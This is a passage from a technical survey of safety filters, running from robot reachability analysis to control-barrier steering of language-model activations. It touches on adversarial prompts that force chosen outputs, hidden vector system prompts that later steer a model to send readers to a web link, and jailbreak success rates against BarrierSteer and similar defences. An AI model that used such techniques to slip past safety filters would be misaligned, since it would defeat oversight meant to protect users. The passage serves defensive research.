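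The equation above also has no disturbance in it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted version that keeps the disturbance as a second player. However, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner then also has to train an opponent or an extra model. The result covers the worst case only if the trained opponent finds it. The survey adds that learning V takes many samples, and that a network can forget earlier cases as it trains on new ones. A learned value function may also be wrong in states that training rarely visited, whereas a grid calculation visits every cell.

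### A safety filter that works from images

All of these methods require someone to write down the failure set, which is easy for a collision but not for a spill. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and no practical set of equations describes how the arm, the soft bag and the sweets affect one another. But a person can tell at once from a photograph whether sweets are on the table.

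Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter from such judgements in three stages:

1. They trained a world model on recorded camera images and robot actions. It has an encoder, which turns images into a latent state, and a second network that predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
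2. They labelled images as safe or failed, and trained a classifier ℓ on the latent states. Its output should be positive for safe images and negative for failed ones.
3. They used reinforcement learning to solve the discounted safety equation inside the world model, so the robot could practise avoiding failure without spilling anything more.

When the robot runs, the filter uses the world model to predict the result of each proposed action. If the predicted state's value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the learned safety policy takes over.

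The equation is nearly the same as in 2019, but most of what goes into it has changed since the aircraft example:

| | Mitchell and colleagues | Fisac and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations | Simulated experience | World model learned from images |
| State | True state | True state | Latent state |
| Failure set | Formula | Formula | Classifier trained on labelled images |
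| Disturbances | Worst case within a bound | Cases sampled in training | Average over the world model's predictions |
| Calculation | Grid | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

The average in the last column can hide a failure, as it could in Safe RLHF, because good outcomes offset a rare bad one. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled predictions instead, but their hardware tests used a world model that makes a single prediction. They trained it to minimise squared error, which also pulls predictions towards an average outcome.

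### Cars, blocks and sweets

To measure how much accuracy is lost by using images, Nakamura and colleagues began with a problem that can be solved exactly on a grid. A simulated car moves at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer round a circular obstacle. One filter received the car's true position and heading, and the other received an overhead image and the heading. The first classified 98.0 per cent of states correctly and the second 97.6 per cent. From 250 starting states in which the exact controller could avoid a crash, the first filter's policy avoided a crash from 246 and the second's from 240. Learning from images therefore reduced performance only slightly here, at least with 2,000 recorded drives that covered the whole area.

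In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed run, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, as they began to tip. It had learned to identify states from which failure was unavoidable, although the people who labelled failures had never marked such states.

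The researchers compared the filter with two alternatives over 50 trials each. One was the unfiltered policy, trained with a penalty for knocking over blocks. The other was a filter, based on a constrained Markov decision process, that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

| Method | Success | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
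| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 22 and 20 per cent is one trial. The latent filter's clearer advantage is that it reached this failure rate while still letting the robot finish the task.

For the bag of sweets, the researchers used a real robot arm and 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed it spilling. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy that lifts the bag from its closed end. The arm spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it dropped a single sweet. A good policy dropped one sweet in total, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

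The filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with some bags of another brand, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model wrongly predicted how they would move. The braking car with worn pads presents the same problem, because only its dynamics have changed and it looks like any other car.

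A robot with this filter tries to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. Nakamura and colleagues say they have no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The filter can also protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so somebody has to record failures first. That is practical for spilled sweets, but nobody would crash 150 cars to collect the same data. The classical method gives no guarantee for the bag either, since nobody can write down what the method needs.

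### When the world model has not seen the failure

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model whose training data included no examples of a car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted such a drive, the predicted car jumped out of the region to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the region as harmless.

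They fix this by counting ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions agree where training data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are missing. The measure of disagreement leaves out randomness that the networks predict, so a noisy but familiar event doesn't count as unknown. If the disagreement about a step exceeds a threshold, the learner adds that step to the failure set and solves the safety equation again with the larger set.

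Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of training. In one task, they took 100 such recordings, found the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of each recording's steps stayed below, and used the 96th smallest of these levels as the threshold. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance that 95 per cent of its steps fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses, which is what matters for safety.

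Seo and colleagues also used a discount, γ, which they raised from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training in the manipulation tasks. If the classifier gives exactly 1 for safe states and −1 for permanent failures, a state that is certain to fail in k steps has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.85, this value is negative only when failure is at most four steps away, or about a quarter of a second at their real robot's 15 images a second. With γ = 0.9999, it is negative when failure is up to 6,931 steps away.

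They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only, as in the earlier work | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
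| Known failures and uncertain steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but with randomness counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed one time in five, and the filter took control for more than a third of the steps. The researchers separated ignorance from randomness because a filter that treats both as danger (last row) prevents slightly more failures but often stops the robot from finishing.

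They tested the new filter on a real robot arm with a Jenga tower, replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with the new filter than with the earlier one. They also added a rule that the robot stops and asks for help when even the backup action has an uncertain result. This works for an arm at a table but not for a car moving at 20 m/s.

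### Two states behind one image

*When World Models Lie* (2026) restores a limited form of worst-case analysis. Its filter compares each prediction with the camera images that follow. It uses recent errors to build a set of possible latent states around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value in that set. The filter therefore becomes more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been less accurate.

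Other researchers are extending latent filters to new machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests one on a walking humanoid that must avoid obstacles, and *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards filters that transfer between robot bodies. A survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), calls such filters indispensable as empirical safeguards, though they lack strict guarantees.

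More training data can't fix a latent state that leaves out something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, a single photograph taken 45 m from the wall looks the same whether the car is moving at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop, or at 25 m/s and needs 62.5 m. If the encoder uses only that photograph, the filter must brake in both cases or in neither. An encoder that also uses earlier images can recover the speed, but not the wear on the brake pads, which no image shows.

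## Language models as dynamical systems

A robot that sees through a camera has to guess at part of its state. A language model looks much better suited to control theory because its state is text, which a computer stores exactly. Research combining control theory and language models has grown quickly since 2023, according to *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026). Much of it studies two standard questions from control theory: whether someone who sees only the output can work out the state, and which outputs someone can bring about by choosing the input.

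### The window as the state

A language model takes account of a limited stretch of text, its context window. Each step adds a new token at the end of the window and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, write this as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t), where u(t) = π(y(t)) and y(t) = φ(x(t)).

Here x is the window, φ is the network, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and π is the rule that picks the next token u from those scores. A shifts the text by one place, and b puts the new token at the end.

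Whoever runs a language model can describe it more accurately than any engineer can describe a car, because the weights determine φ, the software determines π, and the window is stored in the computer's memory. If the software picks tokens at random, the randomness is a disturbance whose distribution is known exactly.

A system can be hard to predict even when its dynamics are known exactly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes text generation as a dynamical system in which attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, can amplify small perturbations. Often the only way to find out what a model will write is to run it. Computing the largest safe set on a grid is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens give about 10^4,699 possible states, compared with 10^12 for the six-variable grid that was already too large for most computers.

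### Recovering the state from the output

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) gives the textbook definitions of controllability and observability. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if one can work out its starting state from its inputs and outputs over some period. For linear systems, engineers can test for each property by computing the rank of a matrix.

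The car is observable from measurements of the gap, because the rate at which the gap shrinks is the speed. It isn't observable from the speedometer alone, which gives no information about the distance to the wall. The car also passes the rank test for controllability, even when it is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and can't avoid a crash. The test puts no limit on the inputs, including braking force, so passing it is no evidence of safety.

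Liu and colleagues proved that an observer can reconstruct a language model's present state from its output once the output has filled the window. The last token in the window is the one the model has just produced, the token before it is the previous output, and so on. With a window of four tokens, the observer knows three of them after three steps. The fourth step pushes out the last prompt token, leaving only output in the window. The theorem assumes that φ and π are deterministic, but the argument only requires the observer to see every token.

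The result is weaker for a long window. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and the reply has 500, the observer learns only those 500 under the theorem. An observer who already has the prompt knows the whole state without it. The theorem also concerns the present state rather than the original prompt, so it doesn't establish observability.

If the provider places a hidden system prompt before the user's words, the user can no longer reliably reconstruct the model's internal trajectory from its output. Liu and colleagues tested this with system prompts that stay permanently in the context window. They tried 100 prompts, each one token long, on two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. As many as 35 per cent of the resulting trajectories on GPT-2, and 20 per cent on LLaMA-2-7B, produced identical text, and observing up to 100 tokens of output did not distinguish them. They then optimised a user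 prompt to make the outputs differ. On GPT-2, this reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1 per cent of the possibilities, which still included more than one trajectory.

Liu and colleagues also built system prompts, made of numerical vectors instead of words, that stay harmless at first. When they asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous, it began with the same explanation under one of these prompts as under an ordinary one, so a user could not yet tell the two apart. It then sent the reader to a web link, whereas under the ordinary prompt it went on to describe what such models are used for.

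*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different output probabilities, so an observer who receives the probability of every possible token could in principle identify a hidden prompt. Hidden prompts are a problem for users and outside auditors, who have to judge a system when they can see only part of its state. The provider doesn't have this problem, because it wrote the system prompt and can give it to a safety filter.

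### Activations as a state

Liu and colleagues argue that the window is only a copy of the data, and that the model's "mental state" is better identified with its activations. Activations are also more practical, because a barrier function needs a margin that changes gradually, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence in one step. Activations are numbers, so a controller can adjust them slightly. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a sensor that measures a feature such as toxicity as a weighted sum of activations. If the measurement is outside an allowed range, a controller makes the smallest change that brings it back. Some methods for steering activations use barrier functions to do this.

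Activations also preserve the input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs almost surely lead to different activations, both before and after training. They found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact input from its activations.

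The objection is that researchers usually work with the activations at one position, but the network computes the next ones from the whole preceding text. *DMDIntel* (2026), which treats each hidden state as a function of the one before, calls this a first-order approximation. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem partly answers the objection, because if the last vector identifies the whole text, then in principle it also determines what follows. But the theorem only guarantees that different texts produce different vectors. The difference may be tiny, so an approximate reading can fail to distinguish a harmless text from a harmful one. Keeping the activations at every position avoids the approximation, but the record grows with each token.

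Some language models have a more compact state by design. Mamba models carry information forward in a fixed-size vector, which they update at each token using equations much like those a control engineer would write. The drawback is that this vector must compress everything the model retains. In the three Mamba models that Mabrok and Zafari examined, recent tokens had much more influence than earlier ones.

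### Four loops, one inside another

Amo Alonso and Pavone divide a language model at work into four dynamical systems, each with its own time scale:

| Axis | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Information carried along the text | Moves to the next position in the text |
| Depth | Activations at all positions | Runs the next layer of the network |
| Generation | The text so far | Adds a token |
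| Interaction | The whole exchange so far | Sends a finished reply and takes in the response |

The loops are nested, so one step of an outer loop requires a complete run of the loops inside it. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Boston and the model replies with a question 11 tokens long. If the network has 32 layers, this single step of the interaction takes 11 steps of generation and 352 steps through the layers.

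The token, depth and generation loops run inside the provider's computer, where a controller can read the state and change it. The interaction loop passes through the outside world:

cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ).

Here c is the context, a is the model's reply or action, and ι is whatever the controller adds, such as a further prompt. The rule ψ covers everything that happens outside, including what the user thinks and what the airline's booking system does. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this loop the hardest to govern, because the controller "can neither read nor write the internal state" behind ψ and can only add text and measure the replies.

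Engineers could prove the lidar-guided drone stable from measurements alone because they had equations for it, but nobody has equations for ψ. For this reason, and because control at this level acts only after the inner loops have finished, Amo Alonso and Pavone want it to be the last line of defence. The difficulty is greatest for agents, whose actions change the world directly.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

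Controllability is usually desirable in an engineered system because the designer's controller chooses the inputs, but many of a chatbot's inputs come from strangers. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) argued that a chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, and concluded that an adversary could steer it to any state. For safety purposes, the user therefore counts as a disturbance. A worst-case guarantee fails if any prompt can produce a harmful output, however unlikely that prompt is.

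An output's low probability gives little protection against a prompt chosen to produce it. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studied which outputs a short added prompt can force. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the set of reachable outputs by sampling, which works without equations for the model or the conversation. They choose an opening prompt and a scorer, which gives each reply a number, and divide the range of scores into N cells. They then proceed as follows:

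1. Draw the user's inputs at random from a chosen distribution.
2. Run the conversation for a set number of turns and score the last reply.
3. Mark the cell that contains the score.
4. Repeat until there are m complete runs, or rollouts.

If a rollout lands in some cell with probability at least p, then all m rollouts miss that cell with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Over N cells, the chance of missing at least one such cell is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this at or below δ, the number of rollouts has to satisfy

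m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

Cheng and colleagues also require m to be at least N. With 20 cells, a precision p of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025)/log(0.95) = 116.8, so 117 rollouts are enough. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the conversation.

Ruling out rare outputs takes many rollouts. At a precision of 0.001, the same 20 cells need 5,989 rollouts, and at one in a million they need about six million. An example in the paper gives too low a figure for eight cells at a precision of 0.001: 2,204 rollouts, when the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 rollouts, the bound on the chance of missing a cell is 88 per cent instead of the intended 5.

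### Gemma and the formal story

Cheng and colleagues tested three small open models on the simple task of writing a very short story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. A neural network scored each story's formality. If the score missed the target, a scripted message told the model its score and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. The researchers repeated this from many opening prompts and looked for formality levels that the model could reach from at least 90 per cent of those prompts.

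One of the three was Gemma3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters. When the first request had no examples, the levels it could reach after five turns covered "barely half the output range", according to Amo Alonso and Pavone. All three models tended to write too formally. When the first request included five scored example stories, Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, at 95 per cent confidence.

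A model could reach every level without producing the one requested, for example by writing formally when asked for slang and using slang when asked for formal writing. The largest Qwen model tested without examples, with 14 billion parameters, wrote stories that missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. Scores picked at random would miss by 0.33.

The statistical statement covers less than the word "reachable" suggests. A cell that a rollout has visited is reachable, but an unvisited cell may also be reachable and just rarely visited. An output with a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout has only an 11 per cent chance of appearing in 117 rollouts. Safety depends on the unvisited cells, and sampling can't support a worst-case claim about them.

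The result also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. Gemma's inputs followed a template with a random number in it, and an attacker would not keep to the template. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10^18 strings of four tokens, and random sampling has almost no chance of finding the one that forces a particular output. Cheng and colleagues list among their limitations that the guarantee does not transfer to new inputs, opening prompts or scorers. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that such a certificate holds whatever the distribution of prompts, but the proof supports Cheng and colleagues. Although the formula for m is valid for any distribution of prompts, p is a probability under the one that the researchers sampled.

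### The text and the world

Even a perfect version of this method would describe only the text, but that is enough for some specifications, such as that a model never print a certain password or always produce a file that another program can read. For these specifications, the failure set is a set of texts, and the state and dynamics are known exactly, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation.

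Most harms depend on something outside the text. In 2024, as Amo Alonso and Pavone recount, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its customer-service chatbot had misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The same words would have been correct at an airline with a different policy. Advice to take two tablets may help one patient and injure another who has kidney disease and hasn't mentioned it, even if the two conversations are identical. In control theory's terms, the text is a measurement of the world, just as a photograph of the wall is for the car.

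The network computes its activations from the text and its weights. They may therefore encode a good guess about the patient, based on what people who write such questions are usually like, but no new fact about this particular patient. The provider can collect more facts by asking questions or consulting a database. Each answer adds to the text, but it may be wrong or out of date.

When a system's state is uncertain, control theory requires the controller to be safe in every state that remains possible. This works for a driver in fog who is unsure of the distance to the wall by only a few metres. But when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, the possible patients include some for whom any dose is dangerous. A chatbot that had to be safe for all of them would be useless, because it could never recommend a dose.

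## Barrier functions applied to text generation

The braking car's barrier function is based on the distance to the wall. Nobody can measure the distance between a sentence and the harm it might do, so researchers who apply barrier functions to language models instead use the score of a classifier, a second network trained to tell acceptable from unacceptable text.

### A filter on the next token

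Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, compare a language model to a vehicle. The generated text is its path, and undesirable text is the obstacle. Their filter sits between the network and the software that picks the next token. It takes the candidates in order of probability, adds each to the text and scores the result. With h as the score, a candidate passes if

h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − α) h(text), with α between 0 and 1.

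The filter collects 30 such tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them. Under the discrete-time barrier condition, each token may lower the score by at most a fraction α of its current value. If the text scores 0.8, the next token must leave a score of at least 0.56 when α is 0.3, and at least 0.16 when α is 0.8. When α is 1, the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects only tokens that take the score below zero.

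In the experiment, Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, had to continue the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" with positive text. The score was a sentiment classifier's value for "positive" minus the larger of its values for "negative" and "neutral". Without a filter, some continuations were discouraging. Miyaoka and Inoue report that every filtered text was positive. Yet one text that passed the blocklist, and that the classifier never scored below zero, ends "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

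CBF-LLM keeps two properties that most learned robot controllers lack: its state is the exact text, and its filter checks the true next state for each candidate token. But nobody has proved that a permitted token always exists. A text can score above zero and still have no sensible continuation that also scores above zero, just as a car 30 m from a wall can already be moving too fast to stop.

In a later version of the work, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) tested the filter on 50 openings from Reddit posts that the unfiltered model tended to continue in a non-positive way. At the strictest setting, α = 0, the text's positivity score may never fall. One text began "I agree with you on almost every point" and degenerated into "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa" while its score kept rising. At this setting, the filter rejected about 350 candidates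 for each token it wrote, and the time per token rose from 0.11 to 0.55 seconds.

The evidence that the graded condition improves on a blocklist is thin. In 2024 the blocklist rejected 210 candidates per text, against 138 with α = 0.8 and 162 with α = 0.3, which Miyaoka and Inoue counted as gentler intervention. In the 2025 test the blocklist rejected 368. Two of the four intermediate settings rejected fewer and two rejected more, and another language model rated all five about equally positive. (The 2025 paper calls its strictest setting equivalent to the blocklist, but by its own formula the blocklist is the mildest.)

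Enforcing a minimum score did help in another comparison. Scoring after every token penalises sentences that start badly and end well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", so Miyaoka and Inoue also tried scoring three tokens at a time. With only two candidates per step, this version never produced a non-positive text, while another method, which takes the best-scoring candidate however low its score, produced one 30 per cent of the time. With five candidates, neither method produced any.

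### Boundaries among the activations

Running a second network on every candidate is slow. A small classifier can instead use the language model's own activations, which are already in memory.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, took their idea from constrained Markov decision processes. There, known safe policies can be used to build a cautious estimate of the set of all policies within the cost limits, and this estimate is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Their method, the safety polytope or SaP, learns such a shape in a space of features computed from the activations. If f is the list of features, a text counts as safe when

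φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every face k,

where training sets the directions φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ. When a text falls outside, the program searches for the nearest activations inside, and the network continues from those. The model's weights stay as they were, which *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) gives as an important feature of the method.

Linear semantic control (LiSeCo), a method by Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, also uses flat boundaries and treats the correction as an optimal control problem. When the only constraint on the activations z is w · z ≤ c, finding the smallest correction requires no search. If z violates the constraint, the correction moves it back along w by a distance of (w · z − c)/‖w‖.

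Flat faces reduce accuracy somewhat. On three models, Chen and colleagues found that the polytope classified between 84 and 91 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 88 to 97 per cent for an ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters. SaP and LiSeCo both move a point back into a region without a condition on how fast it may approach the edge, so neither relies on a barrier function.

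### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat faces with neural networks and the search with a barrier condition.

Its labels come from another classifier, the one in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Tran and colleagues collected models' answers to prompts designed to provoke harm, used the HarmBench classifier to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and copied that label to every token of the answer. For Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their four models, this gave 2.34 million activation vectors labeled safe and 0.41 million labeled unsafe.

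As a result, even the harmless first word of a harmful answer is labelled unsafe. This is like marking every moment of a drive that ended in a crash as unsafe, including the moment the car left the garage. A barrier function needs information about the future, and these labels contain some. But they reflect what the model wrote without correction, whereas the safe set depends on whether the best controller could still have avoided harm.

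BarrierSteer normally trains four barriers b₁ to b₄ together, each a network that turns the activations z into one number. The training loss is

L = Σ_safe Σₖ [−bₖ(z)]₊ + λ Σ_unsafe [minₖ bₖ(z) + ε]₊,

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first part penalises every barrier that is negative at a safe example. The second penalises an unsafe example unless at least one barrier is at or below −ε. Suppose the four barriers give 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, with ε = 0.1. If the example is safe, the loss is 0.2. If it is unsafe, the loss is zero, because one barrier has caught it.

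This loss trains only a classifier, because neither of its parts includes the dynamics. The training of neural barrier functions for robots did take the dynamics into account.

While the model writes, BarrierSteer evaluates the barriers on the activations zₜ of the current token at the 20th layer. If all are at or above zero, it changes nothing. Otherwise it solves a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇bₖ(zₜ) · u + α bₖ(zₜ) ≥ 0 for every k.

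Here zₜ − zₜ₋₁ is the change in the activations since the previous token, and the gradient ∇bₖ points in the direction in which bₖ rises fastest. BarrierSteer then replaces zₜ with zₜ₋₁ + u, and the network continues from the new value.

Suppose a single barrier b rises by 1 for each unit of movement in one direction, and α = 0.01. If b was 0.5 at the previous token and is now −0.3, the step was −0.8. The condition requires a step of at least 0.003, so the correction raises b to 0.503. But if b was −0.5 and is now −0.3, the step of +0.2 already satisfies the condition, so the activations are not corrected and stay on the unsafe side. Tran and colleagues accordingly say that one correction may not bring the model into the safe set.

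Solving the program directly took 34 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B. To save time, Tran and colleagues merge the barriers into one smooth function that is never above the smallest of them:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ).

In the main tests, κ was 100, which puts B at most 0.014 below the smallest of four barriers. With one barrier, the optimization problem has a closed-form solution, a push along the gradient just large enough to satisfy the constraint. This takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 search steps.

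### Why almost any classifier qualifies

A function qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies the barrier condition. Meeting this requirement is the difficult part for a robot, because motors and brakes have limits.

In general, activations under control would follow an equation of the form

dz/dt = f(z) + G(z)u,

where f is the motion the system has by itself and G describes how the input acts on it. Tran and colleagues set f to zero and G to the identity matrix, which leaves dz/dt = u, and they put no limit on u. The rate of change of b is then ∇b · u, and the condition becomes

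∇b · u ≥ −αb.

Where b is zero or positive, u = 0 satisfies the condition, since the right-hand side is zero or negative. Where b is negative and its gradient is not zero, u = c∇b satisfies it for large enough c, because the left-hand side is then c‖∇b‖², which grows in proportion to c. The condition can fail only where b is negative and its gradient is zero.

In this model of the dynamics, almost any smooth classifier is a valid control barrier function, including one that detects whether a text is about cheese or one trained on randomly shuffled labels. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that a classifier is related to harm, or that the language model can be kept from producing harmful text.

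If the driver could set the car's position at will, so that dg/dt = u for the gap g, again with no limit on u, speed would no longer matter. The gap itself would be a valid barrier function, and the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s would be in no danger, because the driver could immediately move it away. The real car's barrier function includes the term v²/10 because brakes act on speed and have limited strength. Without those two facts, there are no doomed states, and the safe set is just the set of states that have not failed yet.

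The control input u does not fully determine how real activations change, because at the next token they also depend on the whole text and on which token the model samples. BarrierSteer measures the latest change, but uses it only as a reference for the controller to stay close to, not to predict the next one. The certificate proves only that the classifier's score would stay acceptable at one layer if the activations changed exactly as the controller set them.

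Restoring the dynamics does not make the test much harder as long as the input is unlimited. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) models the network, including its attention and feedforward layers, in continuous time, with depth treated as time. The controller steers only one extra token, placed before the prompt. The toxicity score depends on the last token, so the control affects the score only through its second derivative, just as braking affects a car's distance from a wall.

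Silvestre and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost every choice of the network's weights. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes this as the key result. Silvestre and colleagues present the generality as a strength, writing that "any generic function can serve as a CBF" (control barrier function), provided that its value can always be changed. The result does establish that a single token at the front generally influences the last one, which is not obvious. But assuming that the value can always be changed is like assuming that a car has brakes of unlimited strength, which would make it safe one metre from a wall at any speed.

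### A margin in an idealised transformer

An ordinary barrier function lets the score settle just above zero, where a small error is enough to cross the line. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, kept the model of Silvestre and colleagues and added a minimum distance ε. Let h be the amount by which toxicity is below its permitted threshold. Their barrier Lyapunov function is, in one version,

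V = ln(h/(h − ε)).

V grows without limit as h falls towards ε, so h stays above ε as long as V stays finite. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101.

A normal Lyapunov function keeps falling, but this one can't, because toxicity cannot drop below zero and h therefore has a maximum. Singh and colleagues choose a target clearance h* and require

dV/dt ≤ −β(V − V(h*)).

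The clearance h has to recover when it is below the target h*, and may shrink when it is above. Under this rule, h provably never falls below its starting value or h*, whichever is smaller.

The proof requires a classifier that is twice differentiable and nowhere flat in the region where the system operates. The first token must influence the last one throughout that region. The text must not initially approach the limit too fast, and the controller must correct it continuously, with no cap on the control input. The necessary input grows without bound near places where the first token's influence fades.

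If the real classifier is not smooth, the controller can use a smooth approximation and keep a margin to allow for the error. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the real one. This guarantee does not cover the difference between the classifier's score and actual harm, which nobody has bounded.

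The test system had two tokens, each a point on a circle, and toxicity depended on the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. Over 150 undisturbed runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the plain barrier filter. Two of the new filter's runs still broke the margin of 0.1. Singh and colleagues suspect that the computer's time steps were the cause, since the theorem assumes continuous correction. The new filter's typical input was 56 times as large as the plain filter's. When an adversary disturbed the input by up to 0.1, the plain filter crossed the threshold in 55 per cent of runs and the new one in 18 per cent. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 78 and 65 per cent.

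The model used by Singh and colleagues leaves out discrete layers, finite precision and the random choice of tokens. They describe their guarantees as statements about the model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

### Steering without a guarantee

Tran and colleagues also limit their claim, stating that BarrierSteer's guarantees are "conditional on the learned barriers accurately capturing the intended safety properties". They add that even activations that look safe can lead to unsafe text, because further layers and the choice of token come afterwards. Their wording has become more careful. In the ICLR abstract of *BarrierSteer*, they called for mechanisms "supported by rigorous theoretical guarantees". In the ICML abstract, they wrote "theoretically grounded" instead.

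BarrierSteer argues in its defence that a well-founded steering rule can be useful without a worst-case guarantee, much as Dawson and colleagues argued for robots. The table's results, given as percentages without and with BarrierSteer, can be used to test this claim. The standard attacks are nine published methods of provoking harmful answers, and the adaptive attack adjusts to the defended model.

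| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
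| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer holds up well against the standard attacks. The test used 80 kinds of harmful request that were absent from training, and SaP, trained on the same data, let between 5 and 24 per cent of attacks through. The way BarrierSteer corrects the activations also matters. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the learned barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed change to the activations. Depending on the change, 12.5 or 18.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with none under BarrierSteer.

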